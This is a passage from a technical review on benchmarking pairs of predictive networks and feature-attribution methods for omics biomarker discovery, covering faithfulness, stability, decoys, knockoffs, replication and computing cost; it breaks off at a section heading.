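The 13 methods listed as multivariate ranked a marker in the top 10 in 26.5 runs on average, compared with 4.3 for the three ablation methods. But the advantage isn't consistent. MOGONET, which uses ablation, succeeded in 10 runs, more than the multivariate methods P-Net (0), GNN-SubNet (6, using GNNExplainer) and asmbPLS-DA (8, using built-in weights). P-Net also scored below the other two ablation methods, which succeeded in 1 and 2 runs, but those differences are too small to rank the three.

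The choice of predictor may also explain part of the average gap. All three ablation methods use networks that link similar patients in a graph, so the benchmark never pairs ablation with a transformer or autoencoder. MOGLAM also links patients in a graph but learns its feature weights during training, and it succeeded in 40 runs. This suggests that graph networks can find markers and that ablation contributes to the gap. However, MOGLAM also learns its graph from the data and penalises its feature weights, so it differs from the ablation methods in more than attribution. Applying ablation and SHAP to the same trained MOGONET would test the effect of attribution directly.

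The 150 runs are also far from independent. Half of them include mutation data. In breast cancer, DIABLO, GAUDI and TMO-Net each succeeded in 15 of the 30 runs, whether the list had 10, 50 or 100 genes. The methods almost always found the cancer gene *TP53* through its mutations, so all three may have succeeded in 15 runs just by finding *TP53* whenever the data included mutations. A method's total can therefore depend heavily on how well it handles one data type.

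Testing complete methods is the right design for someone choosing which published package to run unchanged. But it cannot show which part of a method to keep when building a new one, or whether a weak method would perform well with a better attributor.

### Studies that cross selectors with classifiers

Two recent biomarker benchmarks test combinations of feature selectors and classifiers, rather than predictors and attributors. A selector picks the features before the classifier learns from them, whereas an attributor scores features after the predictor has learned from all of them.

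Bakhmach, Dufossé and colleagues (2026), in *ROOFS*, combined 23 selectors with 11 classifiers to predict resistance to immunotherapy in 435 patients with lung cancer, and repeated the analysis on 100 resamples of the patients. Their main results give each selector's AUC only with its best classifier, so they don't show how it did with the other ten. Eight of the 11 classifiers were best for at least one selector, which hints at an interaction between selector and classifier. But most of the selectors' best AUCs were between 0.66 and 0.72, so some of the differences in which classifier was best could easily be luck.

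They also measured how stable each selector's choices were, and how many true predictors it found when they simulated the outcome. Changing the classifier cannot affect either result, because the selector has already finished its list of variables.

In *When complexity does not pay*, Njume, Petracci and colleagues (2026) paired each of 27 ways of ranking features with each of 11 classifiers, using data on Alzheimer's disease, breast cancer and progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare brain disorder. Fifteen of the ranking methods are single rankers, including SHAP and LIME, and the other 12 combine rankings. Here too, the ranking comes first, so the researchers evaluated a different classifier from the model that SHAP or LIME explained.

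They measure stability by the gap between a combination's best and worst F1 scores across repeated runs. A combination could choose entirely different genes in every run and still look perfectly stable if those genes predicted equally well.

The breast cancer task is too easy for accuracy to separate good combinations from mediocre ones. Tumours differ clearly from control tissue, so nine of the 11 classifiers had an AUC of at least 0.97 before any feature selection. The Alzheimer's data leave more room for differences, with AUCs from 0.61 to 0.85.

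### Studies that cross predictors with attributors

The closest precedents for the design come from outside omics. *ChaosMining* (2024) uses synthetic data to test triplets of a model, an attributor and a noise condition. The attributors are the plain gradient, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and feature ablation. In the numerical tasks, one to ten features determine the outcome and, by default, 100 others are irrelevant. *ChaosMining* repeats each experiment with five random seeds.

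The plain gradient usually identified the relevant features best, but feature ablation beat it when the researchers placed small pictures at a fixed position on photographs of flowers instead of on random noise. The gradient's overall lead may not carry over to gene expression, because all the numerical features were independent and had the same spread, conditions that also favoured it in Koenen and Wright's simulations.

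All four attributors worked better when the model predicted better. A study that tests one attributor on an accurate network and another on a weak one will therefore tend to favour the first attributor, whatever its merits.

In *M4* (2023), a different team (Li, Du and colleagues) tested six attributors on nine image networks and five text networks, leaving out pairs in which the attributor didn't suit the network. They combined five measures of faithfulness into one score. Three of the image networks are ResNets, which differ mainly in their number of layers. The table includes GradCAM, an attributor that scores image regions using a late network layer.

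| Network | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | GradCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −0.54 | −0.67 | 1.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 1.0 | −0.38 | −0.65 |
| ResNet-152 | 1.6 | −1.1 | −0.53 |

GradCAM was best on the 50-layer network, and Integrated Gradients on the two deeper ones. The best attributor varied just as much across the text networks. An attributor designed for transformers came first on DistilBERT, Integrated Gradients on BERT-base and LIME on BERT-large. If the best attributor can change between versions of one architecture, a ranking from one omics network is not a reliable basis for choosing an attributor for another.

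The M4 scores have two limitations as a model for biomarker research. M4 standardised each measure within each network, so the scores in every row add up to about zero. They can show which attributor suits a network but not whether one network is easier to explain than another. M4 also used only one trained copy of each network, so the difference between ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 could come from the architecture or from the particular training run. Distinguishing these explanations would require training each network several times.

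Zhou and colleagues come closest in biology, having applied five attributors to three genomic models for five transcription factors, which are proteins that bind to short DNA sequences called motifs. Averaged over models and factors, the rank correlation between any two attributors was below 0.4. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients agreed best on which 20 positions were most important, with a Jaccard index of 0.494. Two lists of 20 with that index share about 13 positions, although Zhou and colleagues describe this as agreement on fewer than half.

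This design is fully crossed, so a variance model fitted to its scores could show how much the best attributor depends on the genomic model. But a DNA sequence differs from a table of gene expression in that a motif occupies neighbouring positions. The models were also trained on tens of thousands of sequences for most of the factors, whereas an omics study may have a few hundred patients.

### A crossed design for omics data

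A benchmark of pairs would apply every attributor to every trained predictor and give each result a score, such as the number of known markers in the top 100. The researchers could then model the score as

y = μ + P + F + A + I + D + S + e

where

- μ is the overall average
- P is the effect of the predictor design
- F is the effect of the attributor's family
- A is the difference between an attributor and its family's average
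- I is the interaction, or how far a pair departs from what its predictor and attributor would give separately
- D is the effect of the data split
- S is the effect of the random seed, which is specific to each trained network
- e is everything left over, including random sampling by the attributor

In the two-by-two example, P is 0.5 for predictor A, and I is 1.5 when A is used with attributor 1. The researchers can also divide I into a part shared within each family and a part specific to each attributor. If the family part is larger, a rule such as "use propagation methods with this kind of network" would be justified. Otherwise, users need results for each pair.

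Each family needs at least two members. With only one, the effect of the family (F) can't be separated from the effect of the attributor (A), and a bad result for permutation importance would look like a bad result for all perturbation methods. Two members allow only one comparison per family, so three would give a much better estimate of the variation within families. The members must also be able to produce different attributions, which rules out pairing LRP-0 with gradient times input on ReLU networks, where the two are equivalent.

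Researchers group attributors in different ways, so the benchmark should fix its grouping in advance. Moving DeepSHAP from the propagation family to the Shapley family changes F and A but not their sum, so the scores of individual pairs remain valid under any grouping.

The seed term, S, is needed because rankings change with retraining, as Claborne and colleagues found. A study that trains only one copy of each design cannot separate the effect of the predictor design, P, from the effect of the seed.

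Testing attributors on the same trained networks also compares them more precisely. Suppose the seed shifts the number of markers found by the same amount for every attributor, with a standard deviation of 2, and each attributor adds its own error with a standard deviation of 0.5. If two attributors score the same network, the seed effect cancels and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.25), or about 0.7. If each scores a separately trained network, the standard deviation is √(2 × 4.25), or about 2.9. A study with separate networks would therefore need 17 times as many repetitions to be equally precise. In practice the seed affects attributors differently, so the difference in repetitions would be smaller.

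All splits of one cohort reuse the same patients, so only new cohorts can show whether a result holds for other diseases. The best method can also depend on the data. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) tested explanation methods on four model families and 22 datasets. Partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction at each value of a feature, did slightly better than SHAP when the features were independent, but SHAP did better on real data with dependent features. A benchmark with several cohorts should therefore fit the model to each cohort separately, or add terms for the cohort and its interactions.

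### The cost of a full benchmark

The obvious objection is that testing every pair costs too much. A reasonable design might have 6 predictors, 5 seeds, 10 splits and 5 cohorts:

6 × 5 × 10 × 5 = 1,500 trainings

Researchers can apply all the attributors to these networks. Eight attributors, two from each of four families, would produce 12,000 rankings from 1,500 trained networks. If each network takes five minutes to train, training all of them takes 125 hours, compared with 1,000 hours if the researchers retrained them for every attributor.

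Existing benchmarks are already about this large. Twelve of the methods that Li and colleagues tested use deep learning, and 150 runs of each add up to 1,800. Bakhmach and colleagues fitted 253 combinations on each of 100 resamples, for a total of 25,300 fits. They did this on a 2019 laptop, though their models were much smaller than an omics transformer.

Attribution adds computation, and the amount varies widely between attributors. The plain gradient needs one backward pass per patient. Ablating each of 2,000 genes for 100 patients takes 200,000 predictions per network, or 300 million for all 1,500 networks. That is feasible for small networks but slow for large ones. The researchers could run the slowest attributors on only two of the five seeds, using the same two for every predictor, which leaves 600 networks. Attributors that retrain the predictor without each gene can't use the shared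 networks and probably don't belong in the benchmark.

Some predictors and attributors cannot be paired. TreeSHAP works only on tree-based models, and gradient methods need a predictor with usable gradients. Eight of the 20 methods in the benchmark by Li and colleagues take their scores directly from the fitted model or from statistical tests, so they have no separate attributor to swap. These methods can still serve as reference points. DIABLO, a statistical method, placed a marker in the top 10 in 45 runs, and a neural network with an attributor should at least match that to justify its extra complexity.

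A much smaller study could first apply both DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients to DeepKEGG, P-Net, TMO-Net and GENIUS, filling the four empty cells in the grid. It would take 600 training runs, or none if the original networks still exist, and would show whether P-Net's zero comes from the network or from its attributor.

### One score for two questions

A more serious objection is that a pair's score depends on both whether the attributor describes the predictor correctly and whether the predictor relies on real biology. A count of zero known markers in P-Net's top 10 could mean that the network doesn't use the markers, or that it uses them and DeepLIFT fails to show it.

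The objection is correct about any single score. The solution is to report faithfulness (how well the scores reflect what the predictor uses) separately from recovery (how highly they rank known markers). The combination of the two then suggests what to change:

| Faithfulness | Recovery | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | the predictor uses known markers | test the new candidates |
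| high | low | the predictor relies on other features | change the predictor or the data |
| low | high | the attributor favours known markers for some other reason | distrust the new candidates |
| low | low | either part could be at fault | try another attributor first |

Low faithfulness with high recovery is the most misleading combination. An attributor with a zero baseline might rank well-known cancer genes highly just because tumours express them strongly. The list would look convincing, but the predictor would provide no evidence for the unfamiliar genes on it.

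Averaging faithfulness and recovery would lose this information. A pair with a faithfulness of 0.9 and a recovery of 0.1 would get the same 0.5 as a pair with the values swapped, although the two need opposite remedies. Li and colleagues similarly average accuracy and stability when choosing results for their consensus panels, so high stability can offset poor recovery of known markers.

The predictor can limit the recovery of reference markers regardless of the attributor. DeePathNet accepts only genes from its pathway database, which lacks *ERCC2*, the one reference marker for cisplatin response, so no attributor applied to DeePathNet could have found it.

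A predictor's design can also inflate recovery. *Knowledge-guided learning with curated prior genetic biomarkers for robust model interpretation* describes steering survival networks towards genes already linked to a disease. For liver cancer, three ordinary networks placed 24, 16 and 22 curated markers in their top 100, while the guided versions placed 45, 61 and 62. The increase comes from the change in training, so it doesn't measure the attributor's quality. It is also partly circular, because the markers that guided training come from the same kind of list used to score the results. A benchmark should therefore hide some known markers from every predictor and count only those.

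Faithfulness and agreement with known biology can practically be measured on the same predictor-attributor pairs. Zhou and colleagues tested faithfulness by masking the positions that each attributor scored highest and recording how far the prediction fell. They also checked whether the highest-scoring region overlapped the known binding site. With one of the genomic models, all five attributors did fairly well on a factor with a strong motif, with a median overlap above 0.5. For two factors that bind in regions with an unusual base composition, the attributors almost never found the site, and masking their top positions barely changed the prediction. The masking result shows that the attributors had also failed to find what the model used, so what the model learned remains unknown. Without that result, the low overlap would have suggested that the model had learned the wrong biology.

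Selbæk and Hammer separate the questions differently. They turn each explanation into a simple predictor by adding up the effect of every feature, then measure how well it reproduces the original model's predictions and how well it reproduces the real outcomes. If an explanation reproduces the model closely but the outcomes poorly, the model itself is probably weak.

*Beyond XAI* (Modhukur, Patel and Lingasamy, 2026) applies the same principle to individual candidate markers. It grades the evidence for a marker's explanation, biology and clinical use on three separate scales, and a high grade on one cannot offset a low grade on another. To reach the third level on the explanation scale, researchers must test faithfulness and examine credible alternatives to both the model and the attributor. The scheme is still an unvalidated proposal.

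Faithfulness depends on the predictor as well as the attributor, even when it is reported separately. The M4 scores measure only faithfulness, and the best attributor still changed from one ResNet to another. Benchmarks should therefore compute both measures for predictor-attributor pairs.

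## What a benchmark of pairs would need to measure

Faithfulness and recovery do not cover everything that can go wrong with a gene list. The network may have learned nothing, the list may depend on the random seed, or its genes may fail in patients from another hospital. A benchmark of predictor-attributor pairs needs at least eight measurements:

| Measurement | What goes in | What the researchers compute |
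|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | held-out patients | AUC or concordance index |
| Recovery | features known to be true | how highly the scores rank them |
| Faithfulness | altered patients | change in the prediction or in accuracy |
| Stability | new seeds, splits and slightly altered inputs | overlap between one attributor's lists |
| Agreement | one network, several attributors | overlap between their lists, corrected for chance |
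| False discoveries | shuffled outcomes, decoy features | how often irrelevant features rank highly |
| Replication | an independent cohort | share of listed genes that hold up |
| Cost and settings | computing logs | time, memory, and every choice that affects the scores |

### Predictive accuracy

For each trained network, the researchers compute accuracy on patients whose data were not used in training, tuning or gene filtering. If the network predicts no better than guessing, its top genes are not evidence about the disease, however good the attributor is.

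Small test sets make accuracy estimates imprecise. With 50 patients who relapse and 50 who don't, an AUC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.05, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.80. The benchmark should therefore report each network's accuracy alongside that of a simple model, such as a penalised regression, and that of the same network trained on shuffled outcomes. It should also include the weak networks in its results, because users who choose the same design will sometimes train weak ones too.

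High accuracy does not guarantee the right genes, as Bensmail's equally accurate models with different gene lists showed.

### Four sources of true features

To measure recovery, researchers need to know some of the right answers. There are four main ways to get them:

| Source | What the researchers know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated data | every true feature | unrealistic correlations and effects |
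| Real measurements with a planted outcome | every true feature | close correlates of a true gene count as errors |
| Hand-built models | what the model uses | little resemblance to trained networks |
| Curated biomarkers | some of the true features | gaps, and a bias towards well-studied genes |

Planting an outcome means keeping the real gene expression and computing an artificial outcome from chosen genes, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues did with leukaemia samples. This keeps the correlations between genes realistic. But a network may rely on a gene that is closely correlated with a chosen one, which is a mistake under a strict count. The benchmark can report a second count in which any gene correlated above, say, 0.9 with a chosen gene is also correct.

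*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) uses simulated images containing Tetris shapes, so the informative pixels are known. Popular attributors often did no better than random scores or simple edge detection, and the explanations differed greatly between network architectures. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides models whose internal mechanisms are known, such as interactions or effects that cancel out. It tests whether an attributor describes a model correctly, whereas *XAI-TRIS* tests a trained network and an attributor together.

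The researchers also have to decide whether suppressor variables and confounded genes count as true features. Each decision will change which pairs the benchmark favours.

### How well attributors find planted features

In *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods*, Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2024) simulated datasets of 1,000 cases and hid a few true features among up to about 2,000 irrelevant ones (decoys). In the ring data, a case is positive if its values for two features, plotted against each other, fall inside a ring. In the XOR data, a case is positive if exactly one of two features is above its midpoint. Two other datasets combine these patterns, and one of them adds two features with a roughly linear effect.

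They applied ten attributors to a small neural network. For a random forest, they used TreeSHAP and the forest's built-in importance scores. When there were *p* true features, they counted how many of them ranked in the top *p*. The table shows the percentage of true features found, averaged over all the numbers of decoys tested.

| Data (number of true features) | Random ranking | Ten attributors, network | Built-in scores, forest | TreeSHAP, forest |
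|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring (2) | 18 | 30–34 | 100 | 100 |
| XOR (2) | 18 | 55–58 | 55 | 40 |
| Ring and XOR (4) | 20 | 33–36 | 89 | 82 |
| Ring, XOR and sum (6) | 25 | 53–55 | 85 | 78 |

The random level is as high as 18% to 25% because the averages include settings without decoys, in which any ranking scores 100%.

All ten attributors scored within five percentage points of one another on each dataset, while changing the predictor shifted scores by up to 70 points. The predictors' accuracy explains much of this pattern. On the ring data, the network's AUC approached 0.5 once there were more than 32 features. No attributor could have found the true features in a network that had not learned them, so these results are weak evidence of which attributor is best. Even after a 12-hour search for better network settings on each dataset, the best AUC was only 0.570 on the ring data and 0.576 on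 XOR.

The type of signal also matters. Each ring feature is informative by itself, so a decision tree can find it with one split. Neither XOR feature is informative alone, so splitting on one of them gains nothing, and the tree is no more likely to choose it than a decoy. Mutual information, which tests features one at a time, found 93% of the ring features but only 18% of the XOR features, the same as a random ranking. A benchmark with one kind of signal would therefore mostly reward methods suited to it.

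Averaging over easy and hard settings can hide a complete failure. LassoNet, a network that selects features during training, averaged 81.8% on XOR across eleven settings. It scored 100% in the nine settings with up to 512 features, which is enough to produce that average, so it must have scored zero in the two larger ones. Those two are the relevant settings for a table of 2,000 genes.

Another dataset came from a causal graph and included confounding. Most attributors applied to the network placed one of the seven causal features in the top seven, while TreeSHAP applied to the forest placed two. TreeSHAP beat the forest's built-in scores here but had done worse than them on XOR with the same kind of forest, so the better attributor can depend on the data even for one predictor design.

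A benchmark of pairs should shuffle the order of the columns before training, as Passemiers and colleagues did in their experiment. Otherwise, a method that breaks ties by position would get credit for finding true features only because the simulation puts them first.

### A simulation at the scale of omics data

In *A Reproducible and Unified Benchmark of Deep Learning Feature Selection*, Meng, Sun and colleagues simulated 26,000 genes and 350,000 SNPs (single-letter variations in DNA). The outcome depended on 20, 100 or 500 of these features, through linear, curved and interacting effects. They applied DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP, LIME, feature ablation and occlusion to a shared network design, and compared them with Lasso and three methods that select features during training.

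Recall is the share of causal features that appear on a list of top-ranked features. A list of the top 2% contains 520 genes or 7,000 SNPs, and a random list of that size has an expected recall of 2%. With 20 causal genes and 1,000 samples, every method's recall on a top-2% list was below 80%.

The task was much harder with 500 causal features. Even when the list contained a tenth of all features, recall stayed below 40% for genes and below 15% for SNPs, and chance would give 10%. Such a list would contain 2,600 genes or 35,000 SNPs, too many for a laboratory to test.

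EAR-FS and GRACES, two of the methods that select features during training, did best overall. Meng and colleagues conclude that attributors are more useful for checking what a model does than for choosing a small set of features. Because every attributor explained the same network design, the conclusion might not hold for other predictors.

The results for 1,000 and 5,000 patients are not directly comparable, because the simulated effects usually differ too. With 500 causal genes, for example, the linear effect is 4.0 for 1,000 patients and 1.0 for 5,000. To show how many patients a pair needs, a benchmark should keep the effects fixed and change only the number of patients.

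### Incomplete lists of biomarkers

For real diseases, researchers know only some of the true markers. Suppose a disease has 40 true markers among 2,000 genes, and a curated list contains ten of them. A pair that places 20 true markers in its top 100 will include about five curated ones. Its precision is 20%, but scoring it against the curated list gives about 5%, because the undiscovered markers count as errors. Its recall is about 50% whether it is scored against the curated list or all 40 markers.

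Rank-based scores are less sensitive to the gaps. One such score is the AUC of the ranking, the chance that a known marker ranks above a randomly chosen other gene. In the example, 30 of the 1,990 other genes are undiscovered markers, so a true AUC of 0.90 would appear as 0.894. The order of the pairs would not change on average.

This calculation assumes that the known markers are a random sample of the true ones, but they tend to be genes that researchers have studied heavily, perhaps because their effects are large or their expression is easy to measure. The list therefore favours pairs that are good at finding such genes. The benchmark can partly check for this by comparing each known marker with other genes of similar expression and variance.

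An AUC over the whole ranking also counts differences at ranks that no laboratory would test. In the breast cancer network of Higgins and colleagues, Integrated Gradients concentrated known neighbours at the very top but had an AUC below 0.5. The benchmark should therefore also report recall at several list lengths.

Some benchmarks avoid needing to know the true features by training a new model on the selected features and measuring its accuracy. This often fails to separate methods. On GISETTE, a dataset of handwritten digits, Passemiers and colleagues kept the top 3,500 features from each method and trained a random forest on them. Every method scored 0.994 or 0.995 on a measure that combines two kinds of accuracy. But on MADELON, which has only 20 relevant features, the scores ranged from 0.606 to 0.965.

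### Faithfulness without retraining

A deletion test replaces the highest-scoring genes with a baseline value. If the scores are faithful, this should change the prediction more than replacing the same number of randomly chosen genes.

Like shuffling, deletion can create patients unlike any in the training data, so the prediction may change only because the input is strange. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that an algorithm can search for the order of deletion that changes the prediction most. That order gets an excellent test score without describing the network well.

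The replacement value also affects the result. A score measured from the average patient describes the effect of returning a gene to its average, so replacing the gene with zero tests a different effect. If each attributor has its own baseline, no single replacement value is fair to all of them. A benchmark should give the same baseline to every attributor that accepts one, use that baseline as the replacement value in the deletion test, and repeat the test with a second baseline to see whether the ranking changes.

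### Faithfulness with retraining

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed remove and retrain (ROAR) to avoid the problem of strange inputs. They removed the highest-scoring features from all the data, trained a new network on what remained, and measured how far its accuracy fell. Many popular attributors did no better than random scores in this test.

Cai and colleagues argue that the test is at fault. If genes A and B are copies and the network uses only A, a faithful attributor gives A all the credit. But once A is removed, the retrained network uses B and is just as accurate, so the test wrongly scores A as unimportant. Gene expression data contain many near-copies, so this problem could be severe in omics.

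Negative scores cause a less obvious problem. Suppose ten independent genes each point to the correct one of two classes in 80% of patients. Together they classify about 98% of patients correctly. For each patient, a perfect attributor gives positive scores to the genes that point to the patient's true class and negative scores to the rest. If researchers remove every gene with a positive score, the remaining genes all point to the wrong class, and a new network can learn to predict the opposite. About 89% of patients have at least one such gene. The network has to guess for the others, so its accuracy is about 95%, only slightly below the original 98% even though the scores were perfect.

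Ranking by absolute score solves this, because it removes all ten genes from every patient. Removing one cohort-wide list from everyone also works, and is closer to how researchers use gene lists. Neither approach solves the problem of correlated copies.

Cai and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the top features and removing the rest. If A is a copy of B, keeping A alone preserves the accuracy, as it should. They also save time by retraining only the network's final layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, this is about 100 times as fast as full retraining.

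They combined this test with one that removes features by absolute score, and measured the area between the two accuracy curves. A larger area means that the attributor separates useful features from useless ones better. These are their results for two image networks, a convolutional network and a transformer:

| Attributor | ResNet50 | SwinT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.8 | −5.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.6 | 14.4 |
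| Gradient times input | 13.0 | 2.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.5 | 3.3 |
| Expected gradients | 20.7 | 15.6 |
| Integrated Gradients with added noise | 30.1 | 30.1 |

Integrated Gradients clearly beat SmoothGrad on ResNet50 but clearly lost to it on SwinT, so here too the predictor determines which attributor is better.

The argument for the new tests is partly circular. Cai and colleagues expect, on theoretical grounds, that Integrated Gradients will beat SmoothGrad and the plain gradient, and they treat its usual success on the tests as evidence that the tests are good. The tests also replace removed features with the baseline that Integrated Gradients uses, which could favour that method. Checking the tests on models with known mechanisms would be more independent.

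For omics data, a benchmark could report both deletion without retraining and the keep-and-retrain test. A pair that beats random lists in only one of these tests needs further investigation.

### Stability when the prediction stays the same

The benchmark should separately measure stability across seeds, data splits and small input changes. Cross-validation folds share most of their training patients, which makes feature lists look more stable than they would be in a new cohort. Training on two non-overlapping halves of the cohort is a stricter test, although each network then learns from fewer patients.

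An attribution explains a particular prediction, so it should change when the prediction changes. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) therefore compares the attributions for an image and an altered copy only if the network assigns both images to the same class. The alterations were rotation, shifting, brightness changes, added noise, and compression.

On two of the three image collections, about 99% of the shifted, brightened or compressed images failed this condition. Without the filter, nearly all the comparisons on those collections would have been between explanations of different predictions. The failure rate is unusually high because the networks had not been trained on the classes in those two collections. On ImageNet, which they had been trained on, 63% of the altered images kept their predicted class on average.

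The suite uses three measures of stability, each from 0 to 1. Structural similarity compares local patterns in two maps, rank correlation compares the order of all the values, and the Jaccard index compares the 100 highest values. The results for ImageNet were as follows:

| Attributor | Structural similarity | Rank correlation, rescaled | Top-100 Jaccard | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
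| GradCAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

By the combined score, Integrated Gradients is clearly more stable than LIME. But LIME has slightly more overlap in the top 100, and the same is true on the other two collections. For a laboratory that tests only the top of a list, the combined score puts these two attributors in the wrong order.

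The rescaled correlation is also easy to misread. It equals (ρ + 1)/2, where ρ is the ordinary rank correlation, so two unrelated maps score 0.5. The 0.603 for Integrated Gradients corresponds to a ρ of only about 0.21.

Survival networks output a risk rather than a class, so an omics benchmark needs a tolerance for how much the prediction can change. It might compare a patient's attribution scores only if the predicted risk changes by less than two percentage points. A tolerance is useful for classifiers too, since the predicted class can stay the same while its probability falls from 0.99 to 0.51.

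The benchmark can apply the same filter to retraining by comparing only patients for whom both networks predict a similar risk. It should still report the unfiltered result and the share of patients who passed the filter. The filtered result helps show whether explanations change when predictions do not. The unfiltered result shows how much a laboratory's list of genes changes, whatever the cause.

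### Agreement within and between families

To measure agreement, the researchers apply all the attributors to the same trained network, with the same baseline where possible, and compute the chance-corrected overlap between every two lists. They then average these overlaps within and between families.

The usual correction for chance overlap assumes that every gene is equally likely to reach a random list. If two attributors both tend to rank high-variance genes highly, their lists will share more genes than the correction expects, even when the network has learned nothing. The overlap found with networks trained on shuffled outcomes is a more realistic baseline. Suppose two top-100 lists from 2,000 genes share 44 genes with the real outcomes and 30 with shuffled ones. The usual correction subtracts only 5 genes, but 30 of the 44 could come from properties of the data unrelated to the disease.

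The benchmark should also run each attributor that uses random sampling twice on the same predictor and report how well the two runs agree. If two runs of KernelSHAP on the same network share only 60 of their top 100 genes, low agreement between KernelSHAP and another attributor may be partly due to sampling noise.

### Shuffled outcomes and decoy features

An attributor ranks features even when none of them is informative. Passemiers and colleagues trained their network on data that contained only random decoy features. With 64 of them, the network fitted the labels of all 1,000 cases. Its attributions would have explained those predictions, even though no feature was related to the outcome.

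The simplest control is to shuffle the outcomes among patients, retrain the network and repeat the whole analysis. For survival data, each patient's follow-up time and survival status must stay together. If a pair places eight known markers in its top 100 with real outcomes and six with shuffled ones, most of its apparent success comes from a general tendency to rank such genes highly.

Shuffling only within each hospital tests for confounding by hospital. It breaks the link between gene and outcome among patients of the same hospital but keeps the differences between hospitals. If a gene still scores highly, those differences probably explain at least part of its score.

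Researchers can also turn such controls into significance thresholds. Fievet, Broséus and colleagues (2025), in *XAItest*, combine four kinds of model with several importance measures, including SHAP, and test them on six simulated patterns that classical statistical tests miss. Most methods struggled with the complex patterns. The software offers three ways to set a threshold:

- PIMP shuffles the outcome many times, retrains the model each time, and compares each feature's real score with its scores under shuffling.
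- mProbes adds randomised copies of features and checks how often they outrank the real ones.
- simThresh adds one artificial feature, calibrated to have a chosen p-value, and accepts the real features that outscore it.

Repeated retraining takes a lot of computing time. With 2,000 genes, a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.05/2,000 = 0.000025. Estimating a p-value that small by counting shuffles would take about 40,000 retrained networks, or 139 days at five minutes each. Fitting a smooth distribution to fewer shuffled scores is much faster, but the extreme p-values then depend on the shape of that distribution. The simThresh method needs only one trained model, but if scores change with the seed, the threshold will too, so researchers should repeat it with several seeds.

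### Knockoffs

Ordinary decoys lack the correlations of real genes, which can make them too easy to reject. A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a gene that has the same correlations with the other genes but contains no extra information about the outcome. The predictor trains on both the genes and their knockoffs. For each gene, the researchers compute

W = |score of the gene| − |score of its knockoff|

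For an irrelevant gene, W is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of large negative values estimates how many large positive values are false. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below *q*, the researchers choose the smallest threshold *t* for which

(1 + number of genes with W ≤ −t) / (number of genes with W ≥ t) ≤ q

If 40 genes have a W above *t* and three have a W below −*t*, the estimate is (1 + 3)/40, or 10%. Because of the added 1, meeting a limit of 10% requires selecting at least ten genes. A disease with only five true markers would therefore usually produce an empty list.

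Knockoffs require a good model of how all the genes vary together, which is difficult to build for 2,000 genes from a few hundred patients. Limiting false discoveries also doesn't ensure that a method finds many true ones. Passemiers and colleagues tested DeepPINK, a network that uses knockoffs, on data where the correct knockoffs were easy to generate. DeepPINK placed 21% of the ring features at the top of its ranking, close to the 18% expected by chance.

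The theory of controlling false discoveries is becoming more general. *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection* (Sawaya, 2026) gives a method that approximately controls the share of false discoveries in many kinds of deep network, provided the first layer is fully connected. The guarantee still depends on assumptions about how the data were generated.

These methods define a false discovery statistically. A suppressor gene adds information about the outcome once the other genes are known, so knockoffs correctly treat it as relevant. They also correctly treat a confounded gene as relevant if the confounder is not among the inputs. A laboratory looking for disease markers would count both genes as false discoveries.

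### Replication in an independent cohort

The researchers fix the gene list and the predictor before looking at the new cohort. They then measure the predictor's accuracy in that cohort and test each listed gene's association with the outcome. They should also repeat the whole discovery process in the new cohort and report that result separately.

The replication rate needs a reference. Suppose 30 of the 100 listed genes are true markers, and the second cohort is large enough to detect each with a probability of 60%. About 18 true markers will pass at p < 0.05, along with 3.5 of the 70 others. The replication rate is then 21.5%, although 30% of the list is true. If the researchers know the power, they can correct for it:

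(0.215 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.30

This correction fails when far more than 5% of unrelated genes pass. In that case, a random gene list from the same cohort is a better reference.

Replication can mislead if both cohorts share a confounder. A gene that merely reflects tumour stage will replicate wherever stage affects survival. A cohort also stops being an independent test if researchers use it to choose the best of 48 pairs, because the winning pair's result will be partly due to luck. At least one cohort should stay unused until they have made that choice.

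### Computing cost and settings

Computational demands can determine which pairs are practical. On 11 real datasets, Passemiers and colleagues needed an average of 19 seconds for gradient times input, about six minutes for Integrated Gradients, and 3.4 hours for Shapley value sampling. Meng and colleagues could not run LIME, feature ablation or occlusion on the 350,000 simulated SNPs.

A benchmark should record a result as missing when a method runs out of time. Passemiers and colleagues stopped any method that ran for more than three days on a dataset and gave it the lowest rank there. This happened to TreeSHAP on two of the 11 datasets and worsened its average rank, even though nobody knows how good its selections would have been. A reader with more computing time would want to know whether a method ranked low because it was slow or because it was inaccurate.

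The settings matter because an attributor's name alone does not determine its scores. Sarpong and Commey identify five mathematical choices behind these methods and propose a ten-item reporting checklist. The first five rows below apply their choices to omics data, and the last three add other details that affect a gene list.

| Choice | What to report |
|---|---|
| Value function | how the attributor fills in missing genes |
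| Reference | the baseline values, or the number and identity of the background patients |
| Path | its shape and the number of steps |
| Perturbation distribution | size of the noise and number of altered copies |
| Conservation rule | the propagation rule and its treatment of biases |
| Predictor | scaling of the data, architecture, seeds and splits |
| Patients scored | training or held-out patients |
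| Ranking | signed or absolute scores, method of averaging and list length |

Researchers should publish the full scores as well as the top-*k* lists. Others can then try another list length, average the scores differently or add a new measure without retraining anything.

### How a cut-off changes the winner

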